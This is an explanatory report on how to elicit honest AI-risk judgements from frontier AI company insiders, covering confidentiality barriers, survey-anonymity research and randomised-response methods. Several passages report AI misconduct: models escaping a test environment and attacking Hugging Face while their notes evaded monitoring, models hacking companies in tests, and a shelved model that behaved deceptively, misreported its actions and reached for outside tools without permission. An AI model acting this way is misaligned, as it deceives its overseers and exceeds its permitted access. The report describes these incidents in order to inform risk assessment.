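# Eliciting honest industry judgement about AI risks under confidentiality

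## What do AI company insiders know, and what keeps them from saying it?

A small number of companies, called frontier AI companies, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anyone who assesses the risks of AI, whether for a government, an insurer or the public, has to judge what these companies' models can do, how often they misbehave and what is coming next. Employees know a good deal about this that outsiders do not. An insider is a current or former employee of a frontier AI company who has such unpublished knowledge.

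AI company insiders who speak frankly about risks may break a contract, lose money or find it harder to get their next job. For decades, organisers of expert surveys have tried to reduce the fear of speaking frankly by leaving names off the answers or meeting behind closed doors. Some use the Delphi method, which surveys experts in several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see one another's answers without names, and at the end the organiser draws up a statistical summary. These methods are meant to get people to say what they think, but what they think may still be wrong.

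### What insiders know

Some of what insiders know concerns models that nobody outside the companies can use. At a briefing covered in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that the companies had not always switched on internal safeguards. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, a New Voice of Ukraine article relaying a November 2026 story from the news site Axios, reports that researchers at both companies fear new internal models are becoming too powerful to use safely. Outsiders cannot check whether that fear is reasonable without access to the models.

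Companies also test models long before release and largely decide for themselves what to publish. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By the time it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that it met the company's Critical threshold. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Insiders also know how closely the tests resembled the conditions in which the company really uses the model, which no published score shows. Chan suspects that some tests did not resemble those conditions much.

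Incidents become public more easily when they have a victim outside the company who can speak up. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. Gioino adds that the agents had exchanged notes for months beforehand and that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic's Claude models also hacked three companies during tests. Nobody outside the company witnesses a near miss, such as an escape attempt that a filter blocked.

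Insiders also know their company's research plans, including which model to train next, how much computing power to give it, and how much of the research to hand over to AI systems. In September 2026, Chan and others published a paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. The co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. Unlike most readers of the paper, both are well placed to know how far this has already gone inside their own companies.

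### A test result that came out through the press

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had fallen short in alignment testing, which assesses whether an AI system follows human intentions. According to the Journal's findings, summarised in *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

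Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke to the Journal on the record, so the company took part in the disclosure, however the story began. The public learned the company's verdict and the general reasons for it, but neither The News International nor IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) gives a failure rate or describes the tests. The outlets also disagree on what OpenAI decided. Ray writes that the company would not release the model, while the Associated Press story in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes OpenAI as "delaying" it. IANS notes that the company had not said when, or whether, the model could meet its requirements.

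GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, came with a safety overview on the day of its release. A shelved model has no launch document because it isn't launched. A risk assessor who wants to know how bad its test results were should ask the people who ran the tests.

### What keeps them quiet

Contracts are the most visible barrier. A non-disclosure agreement bars employees from sharing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing the company, and can cover opinions based entirely on public facts. This matters for risk assessment because an engineer who puts the chance of a serious accident at 20% may disparage the company without revealing any secret.

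In November 2026 British staff of Google DeepMind protested against a non-disparagement clause in their contracts. The Washington Post broke the story on 3 November, after examining a contract and interviewing two employees. The clause forbids staff to criticise the company in public for the rest of their lives, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had left in October over Google's growing involvement in military AI, told the BBC that she had decided to disregard the restriction. According to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), colleagues then found similar wording in their own contracts, which many had signed as a condition of employment. Dozens joined an internal discussion, where some brought up Orwell's *1984*. Staff also petitioned their managers to remove the clause.

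Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees. A spokesperson told the Post that the company had recently removed the part about former employees from new contracts, and The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as saying: "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." Google also pointed to its internal channels for safety concerns. It has not changed the contracts that staff had already signed, and nobody has disclosed how many people those contracts cover. If Radar Digital describes the new wording correctly, the ban still applies to current employees.

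One employee quoted by The A.V. Club said that an unenforceable clause is there "to basically intimidate people". Whatever Google intended, the clause seems to have that effect even though the company says it will not use it. The company can withdraw that assurance, and the employee would bear the cost of finding out in court whether the clause is enforceable. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, but an employee has to guess beforehand whether a particular remark would qualify. AI company staff had already asked their employers to give up such clauses in the "right to warn" letter of 2024.

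Pay can also discourage employees from speaking, even if nobody threatens them. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity that vests, which means employees come to own it in instalments over several years. An engineer with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would lose $3 million if dismissed after the first year. In 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement risked losing even the equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms after the story. By August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Bad news shortly before a listing can lower the price for every colleague who holds shares, so pressure to stay quiet can come from colleagues as well as management.

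Fear for one's career is harder to document, since the people who feel it tend not to say so. An older case at Google shows how it can arise. Fortune (2021) reported that the company had locked Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, out of its network. Mitchell had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, a former colleague whom the company had pushed out. Google said its systems had detected an account copying thousands of files and sharing them with outsiders. A colleague could not have known whether this or Mitchell's criticism was the real reason, and might well have become more careful either way.

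Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by the marketing firm Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said it had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting. Unless the survey drew its respondents at random from a defined workforce, which marketing surveys seldom do, the 82% describes only the people who answered. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than frontier AI company staff, and the question doesn't separate concerns about safety from concerns about product accuracy. The ranking of reasons may hint at why insiders keep silent, but the 82% figure is not a sound basis for estimating how many do.

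Trade secret law applies even without a contract. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Training methods and unpublished test results can qualify. To explain why a model is worrying, an insider often has to describe how the company built it, and competitors would pay for that information.

Competition law is an obstacle when the insiders come from different companies. Rivals may not simply agree among themselves to hold back products, and regulators can treat an exchange of launch dates or investment plans as a step towards such an agreement. If staff from three companies are asked together when their next models will be ready, the lawyers will object, with some reason. Anthropic's wording reflected this constraint in September 2026, when it said it wanted the industry to find a "lawful,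 verifiable way to work together" on the pace of releases (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*).

Silence about security is different because it can protect the public. A full account of how an AI agent broke out of its test environment might help someone repeat the escape. Gold and colleagues describe a voluntary framework under which the US government would review certain models before launch. Many of the framework's standards will be classified, and survey organisers cannot waive that secrecy.

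If nobody can link an answer to a person, insiders have much less reason to fear dismissal, lost equity or blacklisting, but their legal duties don't change. An anonymous engineer who hands over a training recipe has still broken the contract and probably the law, though they are less likely to be caught. So anonymity helps most with judgements, such as a probability or a ranking of dangers, and least with the facts behind them, which outsiders need in order to check the judgements.

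Some insiders do speak publicly. Nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the US government to regulate the technology and slow its pace. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon also complained that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence because it believed itself the only responsible company. Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic employee, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at under 10% over the next decade.

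The barriers seem to block some kinds of statement more than others. People in the industry, even chief executives, now commonly say that AI in general may end in catastrophe, but they still rarely say that a particular model failed a particular test last week. Specific statements like that are the most useful to a risk assessor.

### Reasons to overstate

Besides the pressures to say less, insiders have reasons to claim too much. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all intellectual work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he left it to users to decide whether this model met the definition. Brockman may well believe the claim, but it is also what a company would like investors,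 customers and recruits to hear in the month of a launch and ahead of a stock market listing. The Movchan survey provides limited evidence of overclaiming, as nearly one in four respondents called their own company's claims about AI overstated.

Claims about danger can serve an interest too. Warning that a model could break into any network also advertises what the model can do. Strict rules may suit a company that can afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals. Someone who resigned in protest has a reputation tied to the danger being real. None of this shows that any particular warning is insincere, but it means an assessor cannot assume that insiders privately think the risks are worse than they say and adjust every estimate upwards.

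### Candour, accuracy and accountability

*Candour* is how closely what a person reports matches what they believe. *Accuracy* is how closely a reported judgement matches what is true or turns out to be true. Someone who sincerely reports a mistaken belief is therefore fully candid but inaccurate. *Shading* is deliberately reporting something different from what one believes in order to serve an interest, and it can make a risk sound larger or smaller than the person thinks it is.

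People use several terms for secrecy interchangeably. Under *anonymity*, nobody, including the organiser, can link an answer to a person. Under *confidentiality*, the organiser can make the link but promises not to reveal it, so the respondent has to trust the organiser's honesty and computer security. *Non-attribution*, which many people know as the Chatham House Rule, allows those present to repeat what someone said but not who said it. A *closed meeting* admits only invited people and leaves no public record. It usually uses non-attribution, but participants are not anonymous to the others in the room, who may include a future employer.

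Removing names takes away some *accountability*, which means that someone has to explain a judgement and bears consequences if it was dishonest or careless. Four things can be accountable, or have someone accountable for them, and secrecy affects each differently.

1. The person. The engineer who gave an estimate has to defend it. Anonymity ends this entirely. Confidentiality leaves a little of it, since the organiser can still go back and ask.
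2. The company. OpenAI has to stand by what Jain said about GPT-6.1 Astra. Unsigned answers from its staff commit it to nothing.
3. The procedure. The organiser has to justify whom it invited, what it asked and how it combined the answers. This survives full anonymity, provided the organiser publishes its methods.
4. The forecast. Once the outcome is known, anyone can compare the two. A panel's average can face this test even if the members remain unknown, though the test is weak for rare events. If a panel says 10% and nothing happens, that settles very little.

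### Why franker answers can be less accurate

A simple model keeps candour and accuracy apart. Write each panel member's answer as a sum:

report = truth + shared error + shading + individual noise

*Shared error* is a mistaken belief that most of the panel sincerely holds, perhaps because its members read the same papers and work with the same tools. *Individual noise* is the part of each person's error that others don't share. Truth, shared error and individual noise together make up what a person believes. Shading is what the person then adds to or takes away from that belief when answering.

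Suppose the true risk of some accident is 10%, and the panel sincerely believes on average that it is 16%, which is 6 points too high. Members report 4 points less than they believe when they have to sign their answers, and exactly what they believe when the answers are anonymous. Assume for now that the noise averages out.

| | Named answers | Anonymous answers |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
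| Shared error | +6 points | +6 points |
| Shading | −4 points | 0 |
| Average report | 12% | 16% |
| Gap between report and belief | 4 points | 0 |
| Gap between report and truth | 2 points | 6 points |

With anonymity, every member now reports an honest belief, as the organiser wanted, but the average is three times as far from the truth as before.

A larger panel would reduce the noise in the average but not the shared error of 6 points. If the individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 8 points, the noise has a standard deviation of 8 divided by the square root of the number of members, or 2 points with 16 people and 1 point with 64. Anonymity would not reduce the shared error either, because people are not hiding it.

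An observer who sees only the two averages, 12% signed and 16% anonymous, can tell that signing lowered the average by 4 points but not which average is closer to the true risk. If the true risk had been 20%, anonymity would have cut the panel's error from 8 points to 4. The anonymous average is closer whenever the true risk is above 14%, the midpoint between the two, and the observer can't tell from the answers alone whether it is.

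Over time, shading can also lead to shared error. If engineers keep their doubts out of internal meetings, their colleagues form sincere beliefs without hearing those doubts. Even if the colleagues then answer an anonymous survey honestly, their answers will reflect the omission.

The named average in the example came out closer to the true risk by luck, so its accuracy is not a reason for the panel to go on signing its answers. The members shaded their answers down by 4 points to stay out of trouble, not to offset their 6-point error. If the company's interests changed and the same people began to shade up by 4 points, the named average would rise to 20% while their beliefs and the true risk stayed the same. An analyst who knows that the panel believes 16%, and who has other evidence that such panels run about 6 points high, can subtract the 6, but if the answers also include an unknown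 amount of shading, the analyst does not know how much to subtract.

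## Do people answer more honestly when they cannot be identified?

Most of the effects of privacy on how frankly people answer are small, and in some studies people were less frank when they had more privacy. Removing names should make people franker if they shade their answers because they fear exposure. Survey researchers have tested this for decades, mostly by asking about drugs, sex, illness and mistakes at work. They put the same questions to similar groups under different degrees of privacy and compare the answers.

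### Questions without an interviewer

On average, people disclose more about mental health symptoms, drug misuse and sexual assault on a form than to an interviewer, as Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) note in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*. A 1999 meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues also supports this.

In 1996 Tourangeau and Smith asked people about sexual behaviour in three ways: on a screen, on a screen with the questions read aloud, and face to face with an interviewer who typed in the answers. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* (Oates, Crichton and colleagues, 2022) reports that people disclosed more in both screen versions. Tourangeau and Smith attributed this to the absence of an interviewer, not to the computer.

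Feeling anonymous may matter less than being alone with the questions. Oates and colleagues held 154 online interviews on sensitive topics and randomly assigned people to seven set-ups, including video, email and chat. They designed one of the two chat set-ups to make people feel identifiable. They found little evidence that the set-up changed people's answers, although with about 22 interviews per set-up they could easily have missed a modest difference. In an earlier pilot, they built a secure, anonymous chat system for people who had bought things like illegal drugs online, but many participants gave their names or personal email addresses anyway.

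### Anonymity compared with confidentiality

A form without a name on it can still be traced to the person who filled it in. To find out how much this matters, Murdoch and colleagues sent 324 men a questionnaire on sexual abuse, combat, mental health and other topics. The men were picked at random from 46,824 American veterans of the 1990–91 Gulf War era who had applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

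The team randomly assigned each man to one of three groups. The first group's questionnaires had a visible code on the front page, so those men had only a promise of confidentiality. For the second group, the code was on the return envelope, and staff separated it from the questionnaire on arrival. The third group used unmarked envelopes and posted a coded card separately to show that they had replied, so nobody could link a man to his answers. About half the men in each group received $10 and the rest $20.

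| | Code on questionnaire | Code on envelope | Separate postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who replied | 56.0% | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| *Of those who replied:* | | | |
| Any sexual abuse | 14.8% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
| Physical abuse in childhood | 57.4% | 59.4% | 75.8% |
| Combat in the Gulf War | 90.2% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Signs of PTSD | 85.2% | 77.1% | 75.8% |

If privacy made the men more honest, the figures should rise from left to right. Only the figures for childhood abuse do, and that pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Reports of sexual abuse more than double in the middle column and then fall back. That peak is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but it consists of 23 men, compared with 9 in each of the other groups, and the team compared many outcomes. Payment affected the response rate more clearly than privacy did. The rate was 68.1% with the $20 payment and 52.8% with the $10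 payment, while the differences between the privacy groups could be due to chance.

Murdoch and colleagues warn against researchers' common assumption that the method yielding the most admissions is the most honest, because each arrangement may have drawn replies from different kinds of men. They hid a short code for a few administrative facts in each questionnaire's return address, which let them compare the men who replied with those who did not, even in the anonymous group. In the envelope group, 65.2% of those who replied had recently used the veterans' mental health services, compared with 35.0% of those who did not reply. In the postcard group, the figures were 33.3% and 45.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

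The same thing could happen in a survey about AI risk. Suppose an organiser invites 100 researchers. Privately, 50 of them put the risk of a particular accident at 30% and the other 50 put it at 10%, so the average belief is 20%. Suppose also that everyone who replies reports exactly what they believe.

| | Replies from the 30% half | Replies from the 10% half | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|
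| Signed survey | 10 | 30 | 15% |
| Anonymous survey | 30 | 30 | 20% |
| Anonymous survey that mostly attracts the worried | 40 | 20 | 23% |

The average moves by up to 8 points even though nobody has become more candid. An organiser who looked only at the averages might conclude that people answered less honestly because the survey was signed. To tell whether the difference comes from candour or from who replied, the organiser needs to know something about the people who did not reply, such as their role or employer.

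### Hospital staff and their regrets

Doctors and nurses asked about their own work resemble AI company staff more closely than veterans do. *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias* (Perneger, Cullati and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of staff at the University Hospitals of Geneva about the patient-care situation they most regretted. The first 1,100 people received return envelopes with a tracking number. An unusually large share of them returned the form with "no" ticked to decline, so the team suspected that the number was putting people off and wrote to another 500 without it.

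Of the eligible staff with numbered envelopes, 30.3% completed the questionnaire, compared with 35.0% of those with unnumbered ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.073). Explicit refusals fell from 23.1% to 17.5%, which is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.016). But the second mailing went out two months after the first, so something else may have changed in between.

The answers also differed slightly. Staff with unnumbered envelopes reported stronger regret on 7 of 19 questions about its intensity. Across all 105 questions, the two groups differed significantly on 12, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Because many of the questions overlap, the researchers also shuffled the group labels 1,000 times to test how often chance would produce a count that extreme, and the result was inconclusive (p = 0.078). Even if the difference is real, it might be because different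 people replied.

Perneger and colleagues then pooled their result with six earlier experiments in health surveys. On average, a tracking number lowered participation by 2.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.4), or about one fewer reply for every 40 people invited. The topic probably mattered much more, since earlier surveys at the same hospital had typically drawn replies from 50% to 60% of staff, and this one drew 31.7%.

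### Promises that make people wary

Respondents can rarely check whether a survey is anonymous, so organisers promise confidentiality. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, von Thurn and Miller, 1995), a meta-analysis of experiments, found that stronger promises improved response slightly when the questions were sensitive, but not in general.

Promises of confidentiality can make people less willing to take part in surveys on harmless topics. Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990), in *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, ran three experiments in Germany, where a census and a new data protection law had made privacy a public issue. In the first, they invited 159 students to a survey on student life. Some read nothing about confidentiality, some read one sentence, and others received a detailed assurance with a leaflet on data protection.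 Fewer students agreed to take part as the promise became stronger.

In the second experiment, with 48 students, those who received the leaflet expected more personal and more threatening questions and thought it more likely that their data would fall into the wrong hands. A single sentence of assurance had no such effect. The third experiment was conducted by post with residents of the town of Viernheim. Of those who received a plain letter, 41.9% agreed to take part, compared with 22.2% of those who also received the detailed assurance and leaflet.

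Hippler and colleagues explain this by a habit from ordinary conversation. People assume that a researcher who brings up confidentiality at length has a reason to. AI company staff already know that questions about failed safety tests are delicate, so a promise of confidentiality is less likely to alarm them, though a long legal notice still might. Hippler and colleagues also cite an American study in which asking people to sign a consent form reduced participation, and asking for a signature would make little sense in an anonymous survey anyway.

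### Less fear, less care

*Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led the students to report more unflattering things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate. It also increased satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer without thinking hard about it. The researchers' explanation is that complete anonymity removes accountability, so people have less reason to answer carefully.

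The veterans' trial allows a rough check of this. Official records showed which men received disability benefits, and the men also reported this themselves. In all three groups, fewer men reported benefits than the records showed. The shortfall was 15 percentage points with a code on the questionnaire, 12 with a code on the envelope and 21 with the separate postcard. Murdoch and colleagues did not test whether these gaps differ from one another, and with fewer than 70 men per group, the differences may be due to chance. Still, the shortfall was largest in the postcard group, which was the most anonymous, as Lelkes and colleagues would predict.

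An organiser can check for careless answers without knowing who gave them. A respondent who gives a higher chance of an accident by 2030 than by 2035 has contradicted themselves, because any accident by 2030 is also an accident by 2035. A respondent who answers 50% to everything may not have thought about any of it. If the survey is confidential rather than anonymous, the organiser can also ask respondents what they meant.

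### From past conduct to forecasts

The trials are better evidence of how candid people are about facts they know than of how candid they are about forecasts. A veteran knows whether he saw combat, whereas an engineer who estimates the chance of a serious accident by 2030 has only a belief to reveal or hide, and that belief may be vague.

When researchers ask about drug use or abuse, they can guess that false answers are mostly denials, because few people would invent something shameful. AI company staff may either overstate or understate a risk, so a higher or lower average among anonymous answers doesn't by itself show that those answers are more honest. Carelessness may also harm a forecast more than an answer about one's own past, because forecasting takes work.

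However, the trials may understate anonymity's effect on insiders. A veteran who returned a coded form risked embarrassment, and a nurse in Geneva perhaps risked an awkward conversation. An engineer who stands to lose $3 million in unvested equity has much more to fear and might gain more from anonymity, but none of these trials tested people with that much at stake.

### Recognised without a name

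An engineer with a lot to lose needs to stay anonymous, and in a small profession deleting names may not be enough. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. Few people test frontier models for deception, and many of them know one another, so an employer and a job title, or a remark about a test that only one team ran, may be enough to identify one of them.

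Colleagues try to guess who wrote anonymous comments, and they do better than chance. Hayne and Rice (1997), in *Attribution accuracy when using anonymity in group support systems*, studied seven workplace groups of 13 to 26 members who had typed unsigned comments into a shared system. Members identified the writer correctly about 12% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Group averages ranged from 1% to 29%.

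Colleagues in smaller groups were better at guessing who wrote each comment. Hayne, Pollard and Rice (2003), in *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems*, repeated the exercise with 124 business students in teams of three to five. The students could skip comments they weren't sure about, and 60% of their guesses were right, against 35% expected by chance. Humorous comments were the easiest to attribute, while longer comments were no easier than short ones.

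Wrong guesses also do harm, because someone who never criticised the company can be blamed for a colleague's anonymous criticism. In the workplace groups, nearly nine in ten guesses were wrong.

### Small cells

Statistics can also reveal individual answers. Suppose an organiser surveys 40 people from five AI companies and publishes the average risk estimate by employer, role (safety or other research) and seniority (senior or junior). This divides them into 20 groups, with an average of two people in each.

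If a cell contains one person, its average is that person's answer. If it contains two, each can work out the other's answer. When the average is 20%, a member who answered 5% knows that the other answered 35%. The 40 people average two per cell, but if they fell into the 20 cells at random, about five cells would contain exactly one person.

The usual remedy is a minimum cell size, for example publishing nothing about any cell with fewer than five people. With 20 cells that would leave almost nothing to publish, so the organiser also has to use coarser categories. The table shows how many cells, on average, would reach five people if respondents fell into them at random.

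| Results broken down by | Cells | People per cell | Cells with five or more | What readers can no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, role and seniority | 20 | 2 | 1.0 | |
| Employer and role | 10 | 4 | 3.7 | Whether senior and junior staff disagree |
| Employer | 5 | 8 | 4.6 | Whether safety staff are more worried than others |
| Role and seniority | 4 | 10 | 3.9 | Whether one company stands out |

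An assessor who wants to know about one company needs answers broken down by employer. But the assessor could not tell from a company average of 20% whether everyone there says 20%, or the safety team says 35% and the rest say 5%. Murdoch and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with their hidden codes. They recorded only whether a man was at least 50 and whether he had served in the Army, so that each code would fit many veterans. This meant giving up finer detail about who had replied.

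A minimum cell size does not protect respondents if readers can work out a withheld answer from the published figures. Suppose eight people from one company give an average of 20%, and the organiser also publishes an average of 15% for the seven junior ones. The eight answers add up to 160 and the seven to 105, so the only senior respondent must have said 55%. To prevent this, the organiser has to withhold the junior average as well as the senior respondent's answer. Large cells also fail to protect respondents when everyone in them agrees. If the organiser reports that all eight put the risk above 10%, readers know this about each of them.

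### Identified by what they write

Free-text answers are harder to protect, and AI has made the problem much worse. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to identify the writer of a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. When the model's stated confidence was 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time across the study's tests.

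Many researchers at AI companies write and review papers for the same conferences. The risk of being identified is greatest for people who have published a lot. The tested model correctly named fewer than 2% of authors whom another model, Claude Opus 5.5, rated as completely unfamiliar. The journalist Kelsey Piper ran a similar test for *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, 2026). Claude could not name friends of hers who had published little, but it sometimes named other people in their circle. An employer could go further than these tests by comparing an anonymous comment with its staff's internal messages.

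Changing one's writing style does not hide the subject matter, which can also help identify an author. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave older AI models only a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors from the same field. The best model chose correctly 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. The 20 researchers who tried the same task were correct 11% of the time, so human performance is a poor guide to how well a model can identify an author.

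Interviews can reveal even more. In December 2025 Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which 125 scientists described how they used AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected 24 transcripts that mentioned published work and used an AI model with web search to trace 6 of them to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. In several cases the identifying details came from answers to follow-up questions, which are the main advantage of an interview over a form. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their transcripts released and that it had redacted them as a courtesy, not as a safeguard.

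Lermen and colleagues later tried their AI agent on 33 of the same interviews and judged that it had correctly identified 9 scientists. It named the wrong person twice and gave no name in the other 22 cases. They had no official list of participants to check these matches against.

A survey would best protect experts' identities if it collected only numbers and tick-box answers, but it would then lose their written reasons for their estimates. Having an AI model rewrite each comment only partly hides who wrote it, according to Desai and colleagues. A comment that mentions a test only four people know about would still point to those four people, however it was worded. The organiser can remove such details and summarise the rest, but outsiders then have less to check and must trust the summary.

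## Can a survey be designed so that no single answer gives anyone away?

Even a survey without written comments exposes people if their employer finds out who ticked which box. Since the 1960s, statisticians have designed questions that reduce this risk by giving each answer more than one possible explanation. The organiser can estimate how many people in a group have something to report without knowing which of them do. But the estimate is much less precise than one from direct questions, which is a serious drawback when the organiser can reach only a few hundred insiders.

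### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the earliest such method, randomised response, in 1965. Suppose an organiser wants to know how many insiders have seen their company withhold a worrying test result from outsiders. Each respondent privately draws a card from a shuffled pack of four. Three cards read "I have seen this happen" and the fourth reads "I have never seen this happen". The respondent says whether the statement on the card is true, but not which card it was. An answer of "true" may therefore come from someone who has seen it happen and drew one of the three cards, or from someone who hasn't and drew the fourth.

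Write π for the share of witnesses, p for the chance of drawing "I have seen this happen" (here 0.75), and λ for the share of people who say "yes". Then λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p). The organiser observes λ̂, the share of "yes" answers in the sample, and works backwards to an estimate of π:

π̂ = (λ̂ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If 40 out of 100 people say "yes", the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30%. With n respondents, its variance is

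π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

The first term is the ordinary sampling error of a direct question, and the second is the extra error from the cards. With 100 respondents and a true share of 30%, the terms are 0.0021 and 0.0075, so the cards raise the standard error from about 4.6 percentage points to 9.8. Directly asking roughly 22 people would give the same precision if they all answered honestly.

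A "yes" still reveals something about the person who gave it. *On Randomized Response Surveys of Binary Characteristics Using Polychotomous Response Variables* (Nayak and Adeshiyan, 2007) gives a formula for how much. In Warner's method, the chance that someone who said "yes" is a witness is πp/λ. With the four cards, that chance is 56%, up from 30% before they answered. The organiser can lower it by making the two statements closer to equally likely, but then needs far more respondents.

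| Chance of drawing "I have seen this happen" | Standard error with 100 people | Equivalent number asked directly | Chance that a "yes" came from a witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (direct question) | 4.6 points | 100 | 100% |
| 90% | 5.9 points | 60 | 79% |
| 75% | 9.8 points | 22 | 56% |
| 60% | 24.9 points | 3 | 39% |

Repeating the question weakens the protection. If the organiser surveys the same people a year later with a fresh draw, there is a 79% probability that anyone who says "yes" both times is a witness. Asking several closely related questions in one survey would have a similar effect.

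Some designs waste less information. Suppose each respondent rolls a die, says "yes" regardless of the truth on a 1 or 2, and answers truthfully otherwise. The chance that a "yes" came from a witness is still 56%, but the standard error falls from 9.8 points to 7.5. Nayak showed in 1994 that the best designs for yes-or-no questions are those in which every witness says "yes". But these designs also make it safe to lie, because a "no" clears the respondent completely. A nervous witness may say "no", and so may a non-witness who doesn't want to say "yes" just because the die requires it.

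Warner's method hides each respondent's true answer even from the organiser, so an employer who seized the completed forms would not learn for certain who the witnesses were. But respondents need a source of randomness that nobody else can observe, so their own die or shuffled pack of cards is better than a button on the organiser's website.

Randomised response's extra error is worth accepting only if enough people would lie when asked directly. QuantEcon's *Randomized Response Surveys* compares the two methods for 1,000 respondents, a true share of 60% and a 70% chance of drawing the sensitive statement. The direct question has the smaller mean squared error if 5% of the people with something to hide deny it, but randomised response does better if 10% do. In the four-card example with 1,000 insiders, randomised response would do better if more than about 9% of witnesses would deny it when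 asked directly. The threshold is about 17% with 300 insiders and about 30% with 100. All of this assumes that everyone follows the instructions.

Small samples can also give impossible results. If 40 people take part and none is a witness, about 10 should say "yes" because of the fourth card. If only 8 do, the formula estimates that the share of witnesses is minus 10%.

### List experiments

A list experiment, or item count, needs no cards. The organiser randomly divides the respondents in two and gives one half a list of harmless statements, such as:

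- I own a bicycle.
- I have been to Japan.
- I read a novel last month.
- I have a brother.

One half of the respondents gets a short list of harmless statements, and the other half gets the same list plus "I have seen my company withhold a worrying test result from outsiders". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the average is 1.90 for the short list and 2.15 for the long one, the difference of 0.25 suggests that 25% of respondents have seen this happen. The harmless statements should be about things the employer doesn't know. If they concerned job title or length of service, the employer could look up which were true of an employee and subtract that number from the employee's total to reveal the sensitive answer.

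This method is even less precise, because the harmless statements add noise and half the sample never sees the sensitive one. If each half has 150 people and its counts have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/150 + 1/150), or about 11.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 48%. Asking 14 people directly would be about as precise, if they all answered honestly.

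Some totals also give people away, because anyone who reports five out of five must be a witness and anyone who reports zero cannot be. The organiser can make these totals rarer by choosing harmless statements that seldom apply to the same person.

### Checks against the truth

Researchers usually test these methods by comparing them with a direct question. Most assume that more admissions mean more honesty, an assumption Murdoch and colleagues warned about. That assumption also fails if people seem to admit to things they haven't done.

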